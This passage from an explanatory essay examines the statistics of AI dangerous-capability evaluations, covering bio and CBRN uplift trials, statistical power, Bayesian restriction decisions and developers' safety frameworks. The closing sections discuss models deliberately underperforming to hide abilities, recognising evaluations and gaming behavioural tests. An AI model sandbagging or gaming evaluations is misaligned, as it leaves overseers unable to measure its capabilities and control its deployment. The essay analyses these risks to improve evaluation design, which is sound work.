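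The control group scored 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each AI group's score by the control group's, which gave 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. It considered the risk acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8 and significantly higher at 5 or above. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was too close to the lower threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3, its stricter tier of safeguards, and that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for ASL-3.

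Anthropic doesn't explain what the ± figures mean. The table shows what three possible meanings would imply for Opus 4. It assumes nine people per group and uses the normal approximation, which slightly understates the uncertainty in groups this small.

| Meaning of ± 13 | Standard error of each average (points) | 95% interval for the gap (points) | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across people | 4.3 | 26 to 50 | 1.8 to 3.9 |
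| Half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 6.6 | 20 to 56 | 1.6 to 5.4 |
| Standard error | 13 | 2 to 74 | 1.0 upwards, no limit |

The last ratio has no upper limit because the control group's true average could be close to zero. All three intervals include 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as safely below the threshold. The conclusion about Sonnet 4 depends more on what ± means, because the upper limit for its ratio is 2.6 if the figures are standard deviations but 3.6 if they are 95% intervals. Anthropic also had other test results suggesting that Sonnet 4 was less capable.

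Ratios are fragile when the control group is small and scores low. If one of nine control participants had scored about 22 points lower, Opus 4's ratio would have reached 2.8. The upper threshold had a different problem. With the control group at 25%, even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached 5. (Anthropic also listed an alternative criterion, "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which would have been out of reach too if it means a gap of 80 points.)

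Even a precise ratio would describe only written plans. Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic considers such trials weak proxies for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people with practical work. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025, without human instruction. The AI group used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, starting with the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks.

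The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. A one-sided Fisher's exact test for a benefit from AI gave a p-value of 0.759, far from significant.

The trial therefore found no effect on its main outcome, and it gives fairly strong evidence against a large absolute effect. A 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, which excludes the 22-point gain the researchers designed the trial to detect.

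But the ratio of the two completion rates is much less certain. It was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI doubling the completion rate. Given that nine people finished, a split of four and five is only about 2.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if AI doubles the rate.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model to all five of the trial's tasks, allowing for differences in skill between participants. For a typical new task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

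Although the AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, the estimate is positive because that group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The estimate uses much more information than nine completions can provide, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that the effects on different tasks are related. The registered test found no effect, but for judging what AI might do, it is more useful to know that the results don't rule out a moderate uplift.

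### When almost nobody finishes

The laboratory trial had a floor effect, meaning the task was so hard that almost everyone got the lowest possible result. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, based on pilot simulations. A difference that large would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people per group. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 30 superforecasters and 47 experts before the trial. Forecasters expected 12% without AI and 27% with it, which was also too high.

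At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take about 250 people per group, even in a one-sided test.

Floor effects are worse in smaller trials. Suppose AI doubles a completion rate from 5% to 10%, and each group has ten people. There is a 21% chance that nobody in either group finishes. If nobody in the control group finishes, at least four people with AI must finish for the result to be significant in a one-sided test, and the chance that four or more do is about 1%.

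Scores out of 100 can have the same problem. Suppose that in another trial with ten people per group, 17 of the 20 score zero, and the other three, all in the AI group, score 50, 6 and 4. The group averages are 6 and 0, which looks like a large difference. But without the top scorer, the AI group's average would fall to about 1.1, and even if AI had no effect, all three people who scored above zero would end up in the same group 21% of the time. The top scorer may be unusually able, or AI may have helped that person unusually well, and we can't tell which from the trial.

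An easier task would let more people finish, but it might no longer resemble the dangerous work. A larger pilot would give a better estimate of the completion rate before researchers commit to a sample size, but would cost more and take longer.

### Reducing the noise from differences between people

Researchers can remove some of the differences between participants instead of recruiting more people. The table uses the earlier example, with a 10-point benefit and a standard deviation of 20 points.

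| Design | People | Standard error (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 10 | 20 | 8.9 | 20% |
| Two groups of 10, matched on experience | 20 | 7.5 | 27% |
| Two groups of 10, adjusted for a baseline test | 20 | 6.4 | 35% |
| Everyone works with and without AI | 20 | 3.5 | 82% |
| Two groups of 75 | 150 | 3.3 | 86% |

The second row assumes that experience explains 30% of the variance in scores. Researchers sort people into blocks with similar experience, then randomly assign half of each block to use AI. This requires little beyond a screening survey, but it guarantees balance only on the traits that researchers measured.

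The third row assumes that scores on a test taken before the trial have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores. Adjusting for the test leaves 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the variance, just as a control variate removes luck from a poker result. The test takes participants' time and may teach them something about the task. It also helps less when almost nobody finishes, because there is little variation in the results to explain.

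The fourth row is a crossover trial, in which each person does one task with AI and another without it. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.7, 20 people give as precise an estimate as two groups of 67. But each person does twice as much work, and the researchers need two equally difficult tasks. A more serious problem is that people who use AI first may remember what they learned from it when they do the second task without it.

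Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues avoided that problem by always putting the work without AI first (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). Their trial for Amazon tested an unnamed pre-release model on plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It had 527 participants, with 35 to 49 per group in each domain. One group wrote a plan without AI, then revised it with AI on a second day. A second group worked only without AI, and a third only with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

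Nobody revised a plan without AI, so the revised plans may have improved only because people had four more hours to work on them. Gupta and colleagues partly guarded against this by counting uplift as material only if they found an improvement both in the revised plans and in plans that people had written with AI from the start. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological domain met these criteria, and a retest after Amazon added safeguards found that the model no longer met them.

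AI may still have provided some uplift in the other three domains. The comparison of new plans for chemical attacks involved 45 people with AI and 92 without. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, that comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit on a single measure. After correcting for 20 comparisons, the benefit would have to be about 14 points to have the same chance of being detected, which is above the researchers' own threshold for a material difference.

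### Measuring progress as well as completion

Researchers can also record intermediate outcomes. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is useful evidence of a benefit, but it is weaker than 21 favorable results in 22 independent comparisons would be, because the comparisons involve the same people, who must complete early steps before later ones.

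Measuring more outcomes also creates more chances for a false positive. With five independent outcomes and a 5% threshold for each, the chance that at least one will be significant by luck is 23%. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the p-value was 0.025. Neither p-value is corrected for the number of outcomes, and the second could be biased if AI affected who kept attending.

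Intermediate outcomes can mislead if researchers define them badly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a reanalysis that checked one task against participants' notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and method in their final attempt, and 12 people completed the task. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12/29), instead of the 21% (12/56) that the original count implied.

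Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, whereas better advice would not have helped much if lack of practical skill had caused nearly all the failures. It is impossible to know, though, how many of the people who used the wrong materials would have succeeded with the right ones.

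### Pooling trials while the models change

Combining eight trials with ten people per group would give about the same precision as one trial with 75 per group, if the true benefit were the same in all eight. If the benefit varied between trials with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average would be 4.7 points instead of 3.2.

The benefit seems to vary widely, even within one generation of models. Gupta and colleagues summarise a trial in which 57 novices did biology tasks on a computer, with models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. AI made them 4.16 times as accurate. The ratio for Opus 4 in Anthropic's planning trial was 2.53, and Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical laboratory task was 1.42. An average of the three would not describe any of these kinds of work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing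 uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work.

Repeating the same trial with newer models would make pooling easier, but each trial is slow and expensive. METR, an evaluation organisation involved in the laboratory trial, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year (METR, 2026). AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year, possibly with joint funding from AI companies. It says most costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward, although a separate estimate for each model would still require enough people using it. If the tasks and the type of participant stayed the same, researchers could also combine the control groups from successive trials, as long as the internet had not become much more helpful between trials.

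## How should a safety decision use a result that remains uncertain?

A safety decision should depend on how likely the model is to be dangerous and on how harmful it would be to clear a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one. Restricting can mean adding safeguards, limiting access or delaying release. A standard significance test limits only how often evaluators restrict harmless models. Developers who restrict a model only after a significant result will therefore clear many dangerous models if their tests are small.

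### What a 5% test controls

Suppose a model with a dangerous capability succeeds in 30% of runs at a test task, while a model without it succeeds in 1%, through a fluke or a scoring error. The table shows the fewest successes that would lead to restricting the model under a 5% significance test, which keeps the chance of a false alarm within 5%.

| Runs | Successes needed to restrict | Chance of restricting an incapable model | Chance of clearing a capable model |
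|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 70% |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 49% |
| 5 | 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 15 | 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 20 | 2 | 2% | 1% |

Every row is a valid 5% test, including the one that misses 70% of capable models. Small uplift trials can miss real effects even more often. If a developer releases a model whenever a trial shows "no significant difference", a trial with ten people per group would lead to release most of the time, whether or not the model helps participants.

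### Deciding after five failures

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is capable, which is what the developer needs to know. Suppose the evaluator gives the model a 20% chance of being capable before the test, which is odds of 0.25. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.99, and each success multiplies them by 0.30/0.01, or 30. After five failures,

odds = 0.25 × (0.70/0.99)⁵ = 0.044

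which is a probability of about 4%.

Whether 4% is low enough depends on the costs. Let P be the probability that the model is capable, M the cost of clearing a capable model, and F the cost of restricting an incapable one. Clearing the model has an expected cost of P × M, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F. Restriction is therefore the better choice when

M/F > (1 − P)/P

At 4%, the right-hand side is about 23. If a missed danger would do 50 times as much harm as a needless restriction, the developer should therefore restrict the model even though it has failed every run. Five more failures would lower the probability to 0.8% and raise the required ratio to 128, so the developer could then lift the restriction.

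The starting probability matters a great deal with so few runs.

| Probability before the test | After no success in five runs | Restrict if a missed danger costs more than | After one success in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 108 times a needless restriction | 28% |
| 20% | 4% | 23 times | 65% |
| 50% | 15% | 6 times | 88% |

The definition of "capable" matters as much. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs may still be dangerous, because an attacker can retry. If the evaluator counts such a model as capable, five failures lower a 20% prior only to 17%, and restriction is right if a missed danger does more than about 5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

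The calculation also assumes that restricting the model removes the danger. If safeguards prevent only half the harm, the required cost ratio doubles, from 23 to 45 in the main example. Safeguards can also fail for a long time before anyone notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic had not spotted the gap earlier.

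### Who should set the prior and the costs?

The developer knows most about the model, but it profits from release, and other people would bear much of the harm from a mistake. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside scientists would trade speed against safety very differently, because a catastrophe would harm them too and they gain much less from going faster. (Cotra works on evaluations at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.)

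Weighing the harms of a wrong decision is partly a question of values, such as how much delay to useful research is worth a given reduction in the risk of an attack. Statistical expertise doesn't settle that, so a public body has a better claim to make that judgment than the developer or the evaluator. The prior probability is closer to an ordinary forecast. Evaluators can base it on earlier models' results and the recent rate of progress. They should write it down before the test so that the result can't influence it, just as poker researchers fix their value estimates before scoring a hand.

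People who disagree about the prior can still use the same evidence. Five failures multiply the odds of skill by 0.18 for anyone who accepts the success rates of 30% and 1%, so each reader can apply a published result to their own prior. They will often reach the same decision. If a missed danger is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, all three priors in the table lead to restriction after five failures, and if it is only three times as bad, all three lead to release.

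This works only if the evidence is public. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of it as possible, so that readers don't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when independent readings would be most useful.

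### Two burdens of proof

A developer could restrict a model only after a test has shown danger, or restrict it unless a test has ruled out a success rate above a stated limit. If the limit is 10%, ruling out anything higher with 95% confidence takes 29 runs without a success. After only five runs, all failures, a developer using the first rule would leave the model unrestricted, while one using the second would restrict it because, at the same confidence level, its success rate could still be as high as 45%.

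The main argument for requiring proof of danger is the harm false alarms cause. Under the second rule, an incapable model that succeeds in 1% of runs would fail a 29-run test a quarter of the time. A 46-run test that allows one success gives the same protection and cuts this to 8%. False alarms can affect people trying to prevent attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safety checks on GPT-6 Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks that seem unrelated to security.

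Competition is another argument for the first rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument against one company pausing, but a much weaker one against adding safeguards to a model that stays on sale.

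The case for requiring proof of safety is that a developer can later lift a restriction, but nobody can undo a catastrophic attack. The developer also decides how much to test, and a rule that restricts a model only on evidence of danger rewards testing less. Suppose a capable model succeeds in 30% of runs and one success triggers restriction. Five runs will catch it 83% of the time, a single run will catch it 30% of the time, and a developer that runs no tests will never catch it. If the rule requires proof of safety instead, a developer that runs fewer than 29 trials can't clear its model at all.

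But the second rule gives developers a reason to test their models with poor tools or unusually hard tasks, so that the models fail. Developers can also benefit from repeating the test. A model with a true success rate of 10% has about a 5% chance of failing all 29 runs of a test, but a 13% chance of doing so in at least one of three such tests. The rule therefore needs to specify the tools and the number of runs in advance, and to count every test.

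The best choice depends on how much harm an unnecessary restriction would do. Suppose a missed danger would do 100 units of harm, needlessly filtering dangerous requests would do 1, and needlessly withholding the model would do 10. Suppose also that either measure would prevent the danger. If there is a 4% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, leaving it unrestricted does 4 units of expected harm. Filtering does about 1, so it is worthwhile, but withholding the model does almost 10, so it is not. Developers should therefore keep mild, reversible safeguards until a model is proven safe, and require stronger evidence of danger before taking more restrictive measures.

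### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

Anthropic applied the second burden of proof when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections, but it could not rule out the need because the model had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the key tests. The uplift trial, in which Opus 4 scored just under the lower threshold, also supported this conclusion.

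The restriction had fairly small drawbacks. Anthropic still sold the model, and its classifiers blocked only a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while using moderately more computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate queries, and said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Because the measure was reversible and the result was so close to the threshold, Anthropic didn't need a larger trial to justify acting.

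### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI also acted before it had a firm answer. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber risk. It paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and closer monitoring.

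By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and built a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control, starting from an ordinary user account. A working attack proves the capability without a large sample. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later, with stronger protections. AISI's cyber-range results, which supported the rating, came in December.

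This sequence makes good use of uncertain evidence. The first results justified temporary controls, and the later ones justified a lasting classification. The drawback was that OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. If the later tests had found no such attacks, some of that delay would have been due to a false alarm.

### What the frameworks require

Neither company's framework sets a fixed statistical rule for inconclusive evidence. For example, one criterion for OpenAI's Critical level is that a model can develop attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as many, or how confident OpenAI must be. In August, OpenAI was willing to act on "cannot rule out", at least for internal security.

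Anthropic's current policy recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. The policy also says that Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It suggests that third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' arguments are adequate.

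Anthropic's earlier commitment was firmer. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the change was needed for flexibility. Flexibility helps when tests become outdated within months, but a company that hasn't set a bound beforehand can wait until it sees the results to decide how much proof is enough.

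### When reviewers agree with the conclusion but not the evidence

Tests can also be inconclusive because models do too well on them. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Relying partly on trends and information from Anthropic, it still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own best task-based tests. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said one of its warning signs, AI doubling the pace of its progress, had not yet occurred, but that it was "less confident" in this assessment.

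METR's reviews separate the best guess about a risk from the strength of the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

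Those judgements are consistent. Anthropic's models would pass under a rule that requires proof of danger, but not under one that requires proof of safety. The doubt about detection is the more serious criticism, because a method that would miss a high risk will produce a low estimate whether the risk is high or low. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

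A second review, which drew on much more non-public data, was similarly mixed on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Errors that more runs don't remove

Larger samples reduce random error, but not bias. One common source of bias is weak elicitation, a failure to draw out a model's full ability. Suppose a model would succeed in 30% of runs with good tools and instructions, but succeeds in only 3% with the evaluator's. Ten runs would most likely produce no successes, giving an exact 95% interval of 0% to 31%, which just includes the true 30%. A thousand runs would produce about 30 successes and an interval of roughly 2% to 4%. The larger test would estimate the wrong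 quantity more precisely, and a developer would be much more likely to conclude from it that the model is safe.

The typical total error combines both parts:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

The bias here is 27 percentage points. With ten runs, the standard error is 5.4 points and the total error is 27.5. With a thousand runs, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, but the total error is still 27.0. The evaluator would do better to spend the money on improving the tools, raising the token budget or training the model on similar tasks, and to keep making these improvements until the success rate stops rising.

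Deliberate underperformance is harder to fix because more runs may not reveal it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable model would hide its ability and perform exactly like an incapable one in every run. With the 20% prior from the earlier example, the probability that the model is capable can't fall below about 2.4%, however many failures the evaluator observes.

| Runs without a success | Probability of capability if the model always tries | Probability if a capable model has a 10% chance of hiding its ability |
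|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | almost zero | 2.4% |

Restriction would remain the right choice after any number of failures if a missed danger were more than 40 times as bad as a false alarm. To get the probability of danger below 2.4%, the evaluator needs a different kind of evidence, such as signs from the model's reasoning or internal workings that it is really trying. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations: its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than the company believes. Cotra similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game tests of their behaviour.

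These biases make failures less informative, but they don't weaken the evidence from a genuine success. Other biases can make a model look too capable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen the answers in training. Repeating the benchmark would not have resolved that concern, so OpenAI built a new one from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have memorised them.
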